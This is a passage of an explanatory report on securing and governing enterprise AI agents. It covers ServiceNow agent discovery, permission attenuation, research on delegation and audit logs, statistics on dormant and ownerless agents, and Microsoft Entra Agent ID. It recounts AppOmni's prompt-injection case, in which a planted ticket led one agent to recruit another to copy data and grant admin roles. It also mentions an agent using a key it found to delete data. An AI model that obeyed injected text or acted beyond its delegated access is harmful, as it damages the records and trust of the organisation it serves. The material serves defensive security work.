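| Team | Agents published to the same channel join one team | Lists records of teams and their members, but no rule for joining |
| Discoverable | On when an agent is published | Describes the switch, but gives no default |
| Identity | The user who started the interaction | The same |
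| Forcing all tools to run without approval | Off | The same |

AppOmni is therefore the main source for the two defaults most specific to discovery, automatic teams and discoverable agents. An administrator could also misread the "discoverable" setting, because ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* defines it as letting the chat invoke an agent that matches something a user types, and doesn't mention other agents.

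The last row matters because AppOmni says these attacks succeed only when tools run without approval. ServiceNow also offers a supervised mode, in which a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. In that mode, the administrator would have seen a request to change a ticket when the task was only to summarise one. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email. It also recommends putting agents with different tasks in separate teams, which limits the other agents a misled agent can call on but doesn't stop anyone from misleading it.

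### ServiceNow's reply and later changes

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation. AppOmni's head of research, Aaron Costello, told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow patched a flaw in its agent software in October 2025, but that flaw was separate from the discovery settings.

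A more relevant change came in December 2025. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that administrators must now configure "role masking" for agents that run as dynamic users. A mask is a list of approved roles, and the agent can use only the invoking user's roles that are on the list. Chen doesn't connect the change to AppOmni's report. Administrators with elevated access can still tick a box to allow all roles, although ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an agentic workflow* advises against it.

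Masks would probably have stopped the agents from granting the administrator role, because neither agent needs that power for its normal work. But masks might not have stopped the copying, because the role an agent needs to update tickets could also let it paste one ticket's text into another.

ServiceNow has also tightened the rules on who may invoke an agent. Newly activated systems on its Australia release block access to any agent that has no explicit access rule, while customers who upgrade have to opt in. This change wouldn't have affected AppOmni's test, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents.

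### Attenuation

Security researchers call it attenuation when each delegate receives only a subset of its delegator's rights. Suppose a user with 20 permissions gives agent A 8 of them. A passes 3 of its 8 to agent B, and B passes 1 of its 3 to agent C:

R(user) ⊇ R(A) ⊇ R(B) ⊇ R(C), with 20, 8, 3 and 1 permissions

No agent that joins the chain after A can have a permission outside A's 8. An attacker who manipulates C can use 1 permission. An administrator can find the worst case by looking only at the permissions the user gave A.

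Suppose that C also has its own account with 12 permissions. One is the permission B passed on, 6 belong to the user but not to A, and the other 5 belong to no one else in the chain. If C uses its account for any request it receives, everyone further up the chain can use those permissions by asking C.

| | Can cause if C has only delegated rights | Can cause if C also has its own account |
|---|---|---|
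| User | 20 | 25 |
| Agent A | 8 | 19 |
| Agent B | 3 | 14 |
| Agent C | 1 | 12 |

A's reach has more than doubled, though its recorded permissions are still the same 8. The user can now trigger 5 actions that they are not permitted to take from their own account.

The first column of numbers reflects role masking. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes how the platform narrows the user's roles first to those approved for the workflow, then to those approved for the agent, and possibly again for a tool. The second column reflects an AI user, to which ServiceNow applies no mask. All of that account's roles become available, and the platform checks the agent's tools against them instead of the narrowed set. A separate rule determines whether the previous component may call the agent, but it doesn't limit what a permitted caller can ask for.

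The platform could restore the bound by letting C use only the permissions that are both in its own account and among those B passed on, which leaves 1 permission. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* similarly says that the initiating person's authorization should be necessary but not sufficient for access further down the chain. However, employees could then never use an agent to look up even a single fact in a system they can't open, and companies create agents with their own accounts partly for such requests. A company that wants to allow these requests has to limit C by giving it very narrow tools.

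Limiting the agents only to the user's rights wouldn't have prevented AppOmni's result, because everything they did was within the administrator's rights. Giving the first agent only the right to read tickets, and limiting the second to what the first could pass on, would have helped. ServiceNow describes checks on the workflow, then the agent, then the tool, but doesn't specify what happens when one agent recruits another. Its definition of a dynamic user includes an agent invoked by a parent agent, so the narrower roles may well carry over.

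Attenuation is also easy to leave out of a new system. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype built for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different vendors find and message each other. The prototype authenticated the sender at every hand-off and rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The remaining weakness appears to have been attenuation, because a separate test of the delegation path showed that nothing checked whether the authority had narrowed.

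### Reaching what another agent can do

An agent that lacks access to a file may still be able to direct one that has it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* offers a way to find such combinations of agents before anyone exploits them. It maps agents, with a link from one to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can message each other directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" is every action assigned to it or to any agent it can reach by following the links.

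The map keeps only links that could have a large effect. To measure this, the theory assigns a distance to each pair of actions:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. In the theory's hypothetical company, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is at depth 1. F is 1.75 for highly sensitive resources, so the distance between one in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two such resources within finance, at depth 2, are only about 0.05 apart. The company chooses a threshold, and a link between two agents counts if the greatest distance between their relevant actions reaches that threshold.

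A system satisfies "least autonomy" if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has authorised every link, and no agents form a combination known in the theory as collusion, which need not be intentional. One form of collusion arises when an agent can influence whoever approves its access. In the invented company, a requesting agent writes evidence that a deciding agent reads, and the decision unlocks a release for the requester. The map flags this pair, although a reviewer who checked the agents one at a time would probably pass both, because each stays well within its distance limit and has no suspicious permissions.

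On this map, every pair of agents in a Now Assist team would count as able to communicate. A team of ten has 45 such pairs. Splitting it into two teams of five, as AppOmni's advice implies, leaves 20. Which agents share a team matters more than the number of pairs, because an agent that reads text from outsiders is safest on a different team from one that can change records.

The theory is a proposal that has been demonstrated only on the invented company. It assigns the same distance to reading a file and deleting it, ignores the order of events, and depends on somebody keeping an accurate map of the organisation. It also assumes that influence can run both ways along any direct channel, which will produce some false alarms.

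Looking only at pairs can be too narrow. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when that capability requires two others at once. For example, one agent might be able to register suppliers and another to approve payments, and a fraudulent payment needs both. Accountants have separated such duties between people for the same reason. The proof shows that checking agents separately can't guarantee safety, but because it uses a deliberately minimal example, it doesn't show how often dangerous combinations occur.

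### Proving that a person stands behind each permission

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) instead ask why an agent is allowed to take a particular action. They add agents to a company's existing access rules and leave employees' own access unchanged. They define several kinds of delegation. A full delegation lets the agent do anything its delegator can, while others restrict the resources, the conditions, the duration or the number of further hand-offs, or require several people to agree.

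Their main result is a proof that the system lets an agent use a resource only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations links the agent to a person who may use that resource, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation where the resource belongs. If the last remaining chain expires or somebody revokes it, the agent loses access. This would prevent agents from keeping access they no longer need, provided somebody set a suitable expiry date.

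In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent the right to read documents and another the right to change code. A malicious document may mislead the reading agent, but that agent can't change code.

A system that requires this proof could still have approved every step in AppOmni's Now Assist test, because the administrator was allowed to read and change both tickets and the agents were working for the administrator. The administrator never wanted the ticket copied, but the proof covers only what a person is allowed to do. It also guarantees only that some authorised person has delegated to the agent. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same planner, the proof alone doesn't stop the planner from using Bob's access on Alice's task. The checks also work only if every request passes through them, so an agent that found a key in a file, as at PocketOS, could bypass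 them.

Ibrahim and Li tested the speed of access checks on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. With 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents. Some checks were much slower, and the average time slightly more than doubled. They reviewed a small sample of decisions by hand but didn't run any AI agents, so the system remains untested with agents that attackers are trying to mislead.

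### What a log has to record

Each hand-off further separates the person who made a request from the agent that carries it out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that in a long chain each agent may become "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". The agents may then pass on a misunderstanding without questioning it, and someone has to work out where it began.

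ServiceNow keeps much of the information needed to trace an agent's actions, but in different places. According to ServiceNow, when a chat triggers an agent, the notes on a ticket show the agent's name, not the name of the user who started the conversation. The tools still run as the logged-in user. Administrators can see logs of agent names, which ServiceNow describes as "a record of who approved the agentic action", but an agent's name doesn't identify the person who gave an approval in supervised mode. Other tables link each conversation to a plan, and each plan to its tasks and tool calls, so an investigator could probably use them to trace a tool call back to the conversation that led to it.

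In AppOmni's test, even a complete chain of delegation would have pointed to the wrong person, because it would have run from the administrator through the first agent to the second and left out the user who wrote the ticket. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a record of who gave authority to whom from a record of where the information came from. A system needs both records to decide whether an action is legitimate, and an investigator needs them to explain it.

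For the copied ticket, a useful log would include the administrator who started the task, both agents, and the identity and roles each one used. It would also include the ticket that contained the instructions, the user who wrote it, the ticket the agents read, and the one they changed. It would show that no person had approved the change. If someone had, it would include that person's name and exactly what they saw and approved, because permission to summarise a ticket isn't permission to copy another one into it.

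Some actions need more than one approval. *SARC* (2026) gives the example of a purchase that the requester, the manager and the finance department must all authorize. It distinguishes actions that need everyone's authority from those that need only one person's, and warns against silently accepting one person's authority when everyone's is required. A log that contains only the manager's approval is therefore ambiguous unless it also records which rule applied.

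The record must also be hard to alter. In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues found that an authorised agent in the middle of a chain could change the authority it had received and produce valid evidence for the new version. Their prototype used one shared secret key to create and check this evidence, so any agent that could check it could also forge it. They call for delegations that later agents can verify as coming from the original source.

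Investigators also have limited time to check which tools an agent ran. ServiceNow says these records expire after 13 months, but an agent's own account can keep its roles until someone removes them.

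## Counts of deployed agents: dormant access and missing owners

AppOmni's test and the deletion at PocketOS show what can go wrong when agents have access they don't need, but not how many agents have it. In 2026, several security companies tried to find out by scanning their customers' systems or surveying IT staff. Scans can find forgotten agents, but only on platforms the scanner can read. Companies that never bought a scanner can still be surveyed, though respondents can report only what they know.

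### Agents that have stopped running

Arrakis Security, which sells security for agents, announced the most detailed of these counts in October 2026. Hackread published the company's press release as *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026). *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. The percentages have different bases, and Pogorelec doesn't state every one.

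| What Arrakis measured | Result | Percentage of which agents |
|---|---|---|
| No run in the past 60 days | 76% | Enabled agents |
| No run in the past 180 days | 44% | Probably enabled agents |
| An unsigned webhook that outsiders could use | About 25% | Dormant agents |
| At least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% | All agents examined |
| Keys or tokens in the configuration that never expire | 19% | Probably all agents examined |
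| A connection to a sensitive service | 70% | All agents examined |
| No verified protection against data leaks on that connection | 99.4% | Agents with a sensitive connection |

An enabled agent can still run if something triggers it, and it keeps its credentials and connections while idle. A webhook trigger is a web address that starts the agent when another program sends it a request. The sender can sign each request with a secret so that the receiver can verify it. Without that check, anyone who learns the address may be able to start the agent. Arrakis also counted a trigger as unsecured if it accepted requests from addresses it should have rejected, or accepted the same request twice.

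A stranger who can start an agent can't necessarily control what it does. Triggering a reporting agent, for example, may only cause it to send the usual report to the usual people. The risk is greater if the agent reads text from the request, because the stranger could then attempt prompt injection.

About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, and 22.9% of all the agents had an unsecured trigger of some kind. These figures are not evidence that dormant agents have weaker triggers than other agents. Dormancy matters more because the access no longer serves a purpose and there may be nobody checking what the agent does.

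Some of these agents were probably waiting for their next scheduled run. A quarterly agent runs about every 91 days, so it looks dormant for the last month of each cycle. Companies tend to run quarterly jobs at the same time, so a count taken late in a quarter could include nearly all of them. The 180-day figure excludes quarterly agents, which makes it the better estimate of how many agents their users have abandoned, although it would still include an agent that runs once a year. But 180 days is much longer than the study, so Arrakis presumably relied on dates that the platforms had kept. An agent whose platform discards old records could look idle for longer than it was.

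The customers were not a random sample. Companies that buy security for agents may have more agents than most, or may manage them more carefully, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Pogorelec doesn't give the exact number of agents or customers, and one large customer with many abandoned experiments could have raised the percentages considerably.

The last two rows of the table are less alarming than they look. Arrakis's sensitive services include AI and language-model services, which many agents need to work, and a connection with no verified protection may still have some.

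Tal Baron, chief executive of Arrakis, says of the dormant agents that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". This is plausible, but Pogorelec reports no count of agents without owners. The study measured when agents last ran, and even an agent with a conscientious owner could be idle.

Many agents may never have been used. *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), a Help Net Security interview about research by Token Security, another security company, reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials. The interviewee, Apelblat, thinks organisations treat agents as "disposable productivity experiments". If so, much of the dormant access comes from trials that somebody set up quickly, and a company could remove it without interrupting any work.

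### What IT staff believe about their agents

Most published figures on whether companies can trace their agents come from questionnaires. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

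Both answers can be true, since a company can know which database an agent uses without having a record of every query. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% of them claimed general visibility but not a complete audit. The question about complete audits is more useful to an investigator, and a survey that asked only about general visibility would have made companies look much better prepared.

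The survey also asked respondents for their two main controls on AI. The least common answer was defining what an agent may do, which only a quarter chose, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". It is unclear who paid for the survey.

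Two other surveys have sponsors with an interest in the answers. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reported in March that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents and other software, commissioned that survey. Akeyless (2026), which sells storage for credentials, found that only 44% of organisations said they knew where all their agents' credentials were. The true share may be lower, because some respondents may have forgotten about some credentials. But a cautious respondent might also say no because of the word "all", despite knowing where nearly every credential is.

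CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) reports the largest number in circulation, an estimate by the software vendor Gravitee that organisations in the United States and Britain use three million agents and that at least half are ungoverned. This estimate is also based on a survey, of 750 IT executives and practitioners in December 2025. The total must be an extrapolation from their answers, and "at risk of going rogue" is Gravitee's description of agents without oversight, not a measurement of their behaviour.

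Nudge Security, which also sells security software, took its figures from customers' systems instead. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). Nudge could count only the agents it detected. One person could review seven agents, but more than half of these organisations had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own administrative pages and permission rules. The agents ran on 15 platforms in all.

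Nudge also found at least one connection to Anthropic's services in 74% of organisations and to OpenAI's in 67%. Most were OAuth grants that an employee had approved. Vercel's intruder exploited this kind of access, although a connection isn't necessarily an agent.

### Unused permissions that agents could inherit

When an agent runs on an employee's account, its access depends on what the employer has given that person. Oso, which sells authorization software, and Cyera, which sells data security, analysed how 2.4 million workers used their 3.6 billion permissions, an average of about 1,500 each. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), the workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days.

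The two companies disagree about what the 4% means. In Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), it is the percentage of workers who did anything in most applications, and those workers used 17% of their permissions. Oso gives both this version and another, in which 4% is the percentage of permissions used. The two are hard to reconcile. If everyone had about the same number of permissions, and only 4% of workers were active and used 17% of theirs, the whole workforce would have used less than 1%. To bring the total up to 4%, active workers would need, on average, more than seven times as many permissions as their colleagues.

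The 17% figure is probably more relevant to agents. An employee who builds an agent for a sales system usually works in that system already, and so counts as an active user. The agent would then inherit roughly five unused permissions for every one its maker uses. The 4% figure is lower partly because many people have accounts in applications they never open.

Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it once, so someone who can read 1,000 documents and opens one counts as using the whole permission. Workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, according to a separate measure of individual records. An agent with the same access could open the other 91% only if it had a suitable tool. Oso's comparison has an agent reading everything within seconds, but Oso labels it illustrative.

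The most powerful permissions matter more than these averages. In the Salesforce systems that Cyera examined, administrators typically made up about 5% of users, but nearly 30% in some companies. The "Modify All Data" permission lets its holder change or delete any record regardless of the normal sharing rules. An agent connected through an account with this permission could do the same if its tools allowed it. Cyera also writes that 13% of workers can reach regulated data and 31% can modify or delete it, which is impossible because workers can't modify data they can't reach. Oso's version is consistent because it applies the 31% to sensitive data, a broader category.

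Some unused permissions are still necessary. A finance manager may need one only at the end of the year, and an engineer may need another only in an emergency. Observing use for 90 days would miss both cases, although Cyera says that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. Oso acknowledges that its data comes from companies that already invest in managing access. If those companies are more careful than most, permissions elsewhere may be broader still.

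Oso describes the study as the first, to its knowledge, of how people use permissions in production. Microsoft had published similar measurements for cloud infrastructure years earlier. In risk assessments at more than 150 organisations, Microsoft (2021) found that more than 90% of identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 assessments, found that 1% of permissions were in use. Microsoft was selling a permissions management product at the time.

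The 2023 report also contains the closest precedent for Arrakis's result. Over 80% of the identities belonging to applications, scripts and other programs had used none of their permissions in 90 days, twice the percentage in 2021. Companies were evidently leaving programs with unused access before they had many agents. An employee with no programming training can now create such a program in an afternoon and connect it to a personal account.

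### Why a complete list is hard to make

A company has to find its agents before it can review them. Each platform lists only the agents built on it, so a company with agents on several platforms has several lists. Microsoft tries to combine some of those lists in its security product, Defender, whose inventory covers agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. That inventory would not include an agent built in Zapier, one of the platforms where Nudge often found agents.

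Even supported agents are listed only after some setup. For Copilot Studio agents, according to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, a company needs the right licences and must opt in to preview features. One administrator must then turn on discovery in Defender, and a Power Platform administrator must turn on a matching setting elsewhere. Without the matching setting, the list may be empty even if the company has hundreds of agents.

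Searching for agents' accounts misses many agents because they have no accounts of their own. They use an employee's login or a team's shared connection, so they add no entry to the company's account directory. Markovic adds that these agents run inside online platforms, where software that monitors company laptops can't detect them. On Vertex AI, agents may have an account, but every agent in the project can share it.

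Logs have the same weakness. Nudge warns customers that "your logs show the employee, not the agent", which may be why so many respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey couldn't tell the two apart. Logs can also omit changes to an agent. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that for about four weeks in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log some changes to how agents were shared, authenticated and published. An administrator who later searched the log for agents shared in that period could have missed some.

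Copying creates agents that are easy to overlook. A colleague who finds an agent useful may duplicate it and change a few instructions, and the two versions then have separate owners and histories. Microsoft warns that makers also copy MCP tool configurations between agents and leave them active after the original need has passed. Removing a tool from the original agent doesn't remove it from agents that received a copy.

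Other agents come with products that the company never chose to buy. A supplier may add an agent to a project tracker that employees already use, or an employee may sign up for a free service. Many companies use single sign-on, which lets staff open approved products with one company login and gives administrators a list of those products. *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports nearly 1,000 outside products with built-in AI that were not connected to single sign-on in the environments studied. This figure counts products rather than agents, and many of them may contain only a writing assistant that can't take actions.

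### One agent in four registries

An invented example shows how these gaps combine. A sales analyst uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that finds contracts about to expire and drafts reminders to customers. The agent reads the customer database with the analyst's credentials. A colleague in another department copies the agent and connects the copy with a different login. The colleague also signs up for a free translation service, whose built-in agent reads the drafts in the colleague's mailbox and translates them.

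| Registry | What it would show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's inventory | The original and the copy, with their owners and recent use | The translation agent, and everything the two logins can open in the database |
| Defender's inventory | The original and the copy, if both administrators have turned on discovery | The translation agent, which runs on an unsupported platform |
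| The company's directory of accounts | The analyst and the colleague | All three agents, because none has its own account |
| The customer database's list of connections | Two connections in the employees' names | Which agents use the connections, and for what |

The company could find the translation service in a fifth place, the list of applications connected to employees' mailboxes. That list would show the product's name and permission scopes, but it might not show that the product contains an agent or that the agent handles contract reminders.

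Combining the lists would be of limited help because they share no identifier. One contains agents, another people, and another connections. An administrator would have to ask the colleague to find out that two agents and a translation service are all part of the same job. If the analyst then left and the company disabled the analyst's account, the original agent would stop reading the database, but the copy would continue under the colleague's login. An administrator who dealt only with the original might believe that the whole arrangement had ended.

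### Who could own an agent

Once a company finds an agent, someone has to decide whether it should keep its access. That person needs to know what the agent is for and be able to change or revoke its access, but the person who knows the agent's purpose is usually not the one who controls its access.

| Possible owner | Can change the agent's access? | Can revoke it? | Knows its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
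| Maker | Yes, by changing its tools and connections | Usually, for connections the maker created | The original purpose, but perhaps not later uses |
| User | Only by supplying their own credentials | Only their own sign-in | Their own use of it |
| Business team | Usually only through the maker or an administrator | By asking someone else | Often best placed to say if the work is still needed |
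| Platform administrator | Partly, through settings and policies | Can stop the agent, but perhaps not the account or key behind it | Rarely |
| Vendor | Can change what its product requests or allows | Can revoke tokens it holds, or close the product | Knows the product, but not why this customer uses it |

Many platforms record an agent's maker as its owner from the start, but the maker may have built it as a favour for another team or may have forgotten it. A maker who changes jobs no longer sees whether anyone depends on the agent. The administrator of the connected database could also cut off access, but would see only the maker's login and might not know that an agent was using it.

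Nandakumara told Zorz that the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. Nandakumara said the vendor "is never the answer". This division matches responsibility to knowledge better than making the security team own everything, but it assumes that a leader approved the agent. In the invented example, nobody approved either version, and the two employees' managers may not know that the agents exist.

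It also leaves the business leader dependent on an administrator to make changes. That can work if the company names both people and the administrator acts when the leader says the agent is no longer needed. Financial firms may adopt such arrangements first because, according to Nandakumara, Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for the results of AI.

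Companies can instead assign owners automatically. Microsoft 365 administrators can set rules that find agents without owners and transfer them to the former owner's manager, according to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 admins can now reassign ownerless Copilot agents* (2026). The manager is likely to know what the department does, but one who inherits 30 agents after a reorganisation may never have opened any of them. The inventory would then list an owner for every agent, although nobody would know whether the agents were still needed.

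Transferring an agent to a manager to restore control over it may also give the manager confidential material that they couldn't previously read. Microsoft says that in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the new owner of a shared agent can open any files the previous owner uploaded to it, and that the new owner of a Copilot Studio agent can read all of its past conversations if they have permission to read transcripts.

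### Finding and retiring agents in Copilot Studio

Microsoft calls an agent dormant if nobody has invoked it for weeks, and orphaned if its owner has left or has a deactivated account. An agent can be both, but an orphaned agent may still be used every day. Its users might not discover that it has no owner until it gives a wrong answer and they look for someone to fix it.

Defender offers ready-made queries for each problem. One lists published agents dormant for 30 days, and another lists unpublished drafts not modified for 30 days. Others find unused actions and dormant connections that rely on a maker's credentials. The 30-day limit is half of Arrakis's, so an agent that runs once a quarter would be listed for most of the quarter. An administrator should therefore ask about the listed agents before deleting any.

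The query for orphaned agents, as reposted under the title *AI Agents*, first lists all enabled user accounts. It then takes each agent's latest record, leaves out deleted agents, and returns the remaining agents whose owner isn't on the list. This version skips agents in the registry of Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents across platforms; a separate query covers those.

The method is simple and should find most agents whose owners have left. It misses agents whose owners have only changed roles, although Microsoft's instructions for reassigning orphaned agents list a change of role as one cause. It would also miss an agent that belongs to a working shared account, even if no specific person is responsible for the agent. It would wrongly flag an agent whose owner has an account that is missing from the identity records.

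An administrator who finds a suspect agent can quarantine it. Microsoft says that users and makers can still see a quarantined agent but can't use it, and that administrators can reverse the decision. This makes quarantine a cautious way to test whether anyone needs the agent, since a person who depends on it will probably complain. The test has to last longer than the usual gap between the agent's uses, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report could spend two months in quarantine without anybody missing it.

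If an administrator tries to quarantine a classic chatbot, the earlier kind of Copilot Studio agent, the platform reports success but the chatbot remains available. An administrator who relied on that response would wrongly record the chatbot as stopped.

The controls in the Microsoft 365 admin center also vary by platform. Administrators can block an agent, but Microsoft says that blocking one built in SharePoint or Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, so it may still work elsewhere. They can reassign a shared agent only if it was built in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, a simpler tool for making agents. Deleting an Agent Builder agent also permanently deletes its files, so a mistaken deletion does much more harm than a mistaken quarantine.

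Microsoft advises administrators to confirm each agent's business purpose with its owner, find new owners for orphaned agents that are still useful, retire the rest, and remove stale connections. The last step is easy to skip because the agent has already stopped. The quarantine instructions don't mention revoking the agent's credentials. Arrakis's dormancy figures cover only enabled agents, so a company could improve its result by disabling every idle agent while leaving all their keys valid.

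## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: giving each agent an identity and a responsible person

Agents that run on an employee's login have no account of their own, so the company's directory doesn't list them and nobody has to answer for them. Microsoft designed Entra Agent ID to deal with both problems. It is part of Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service for companies' employee and program accounts. Each agent gets its own identity in the directory, and each identity needs a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. Microsoft has released the system for general use, though several of its lifecycle controls are still in preview.

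### Blueprints and identities

Agent identities come from a template called a blueprint, and one blueprint can produce many identities. According to Microsoft, the blueprint holds the credentials. When an agent needs to use a service, its software presents those credentials to Entra and requests an access token for that agent's identity. Some systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft lets a company pair the identity with a user account labelled as an agent's. The identity and the user account can have different access, so an administrator has to review both.

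A blueprint can also pass permissions to its agents. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, an administrator can list up to 40 scopes for agents to inherit for each connected service, or let them inherit every scope the blueprint has, including any added later. New agents receive inherited scopes without a consent prompt. Microsoft blocks some powerful scopes from inheritance and recommends starting with a short list.

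Letting agents inherit everything can spread access quickly. A blueprint can normally have up to 250 agent identities, so a scope that an administrator adds for one agent could reach 249 others. Agents that share the default account on Vertex AI accumulate access in much the same way, but with Agent ID, administrators can at least tell the agents apart in the logs.

### Owners and sponsors

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between different people. An owner looks after the technical side, and a sponsor decides whether the agent is still needed and what access it should have. An agent can also have a manager, who can request access for its user account.

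| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required? | No | Yes, for new identities and blueprints | No |
| Who can hold the role | Users and programs | Users and some kinds of group | Individual users |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | Yes | No | No |
| Delete it | Yes, permanently if necessary | Yes, but an owner can restore it | No |

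Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether sponsors can re-enable agents. The wording Microsoft added in September 2026, reproduced in *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), makes clear that they need help from an owner or administrator. A sponsor who suspects a problem can stop an agent immediately, but may therefore hesitate to disable one just to find out whether anyone still needs it.

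The sponsor requirement doesn't guarantee that any particular person feels responsible. An identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including guests from outside the company. Up to five of the sponsors can be groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. A company could therefore satisfy the rule by naming a whole department, and each member might assume that a colleague was reviewing the agent.

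### From creation to a change of purpose

If the maker of the hypothetical support agent that later became a refund agent built it in Copilot Studio today, Copilot Studio would automatically create an identity for it before the maker published anything. Simform, a software consultancy, dates this requirement to July 2026, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported on 30 November that companies could not opt out.

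The maker also becomes the sponsor automatically. Microsoft says that sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them, but somebody has to make that change by hand. Simform found no documented setting for naming a different sponsor by default. Until the sponsor is changed, the maker stays accountable for the support agent, even if they no longer have anything to do with customer support.

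When the maker publishes the agent, Copilot Studio adds scopes to the agent's identity for the connectors it uses. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, these scopes cover every operation a connector offers if the maker adds the whole connector, but only the selected actions if the maker adds them individually.

To switch the agent to refunds, the maker adds a payment tool and publishes again, which adds the new scope. If the maker also removes the tool for reading orders, publishing removes that scope. This is an improvement on an ordinary account, where removing a tool and revoking its permission are separate jobs, but the maker still has to remember to remove the old tool. Microsoft recommends mandatory re-approval when an agent's work changes materially, but its description of publishing includes no such step. Asking the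 sponsor to re-approve would add little here, because the sponsor is the maker.

Companies can grant other kinds of access through access packages, which bundle group memberships, API permissions and directory roles. An agent, its sponsor or an administrator can start the process, and a policy sets when the access ends. The sponsor gets a warning before then and can request an extension, which needs fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access expires, whereas an ordinary grant stays in place until someone removes it.

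The expiry date applies only to access granted through a package. A sponsor may also request every extension without checking what the agent still uses.

### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of what happens when a sponsor leaves. Its general guide to managing agents says that Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* agrees but warns that the transfer is silent unless a workflow sends notifications. The agent keeps its permissions, and a manager who isn't notified may not know they are now responsible for it.

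But Microsoft's instructions for those workflows list "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator must add. The task would seem unnecessary if the transfer always happened anyway. Simform concludes that sponsorship moves only through this task, and only if the directory records a manager for the departing employee. It found no documented fallback for employees without one.

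Simform's reading may well be right. The general guide lists only the two notification tasks, which suggests Microsoft wrote it before adding the third. But Simform doesn't report testing this. An administrator could test it by disabling a trial account that sponsors a harmless agent. The ready-made workflow template for a departing sponsor also requires an Agent 365 licence, according to *Lifecycle Workflow Templates* (2026).

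Under either description, the departure doesn't reduce the agent's access. Assigning a new sponsor also doesn't change the login the agent's tools use, so tools that use the maker's credentials will probably still fail when the company disables the maker's account.

### Retirement

A sponsor can disable the agent or delete its identity, and deleting the agent in Copilot Studio also removes its identity. Until recently, a person had to notice that the agent was no longer needed. In May 2026, Microsoft employees answering customers' questions said that periodic reviews were "handled manually" and that more automation was planned.

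Some of that automation is now available in preview. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn this policy on. Another preview feature lets administrators require people to reconfirm periodically that an agent is still needed.

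The 90-day limit would suit most abandoned experiments, but it might disable a quarterly agent the day before its next run. The owner would get a month's warning, but agents aren't required to have an owner, so administrators should set the fallback recipients that the policy allows. They have a year to restore a disabled agent before it is deleted, in case it turns out to be useful.

Abandoned identities also count towards the number of objects a company can keep in its directory, usually 50,000, or 300,000 if it has verified its web domain. When the directory is too full, Copilot Studio cannot create new agents. That would prompt somebody to look for old agents, but most companies are probably a long way from the limit.

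### What a separate identity changes

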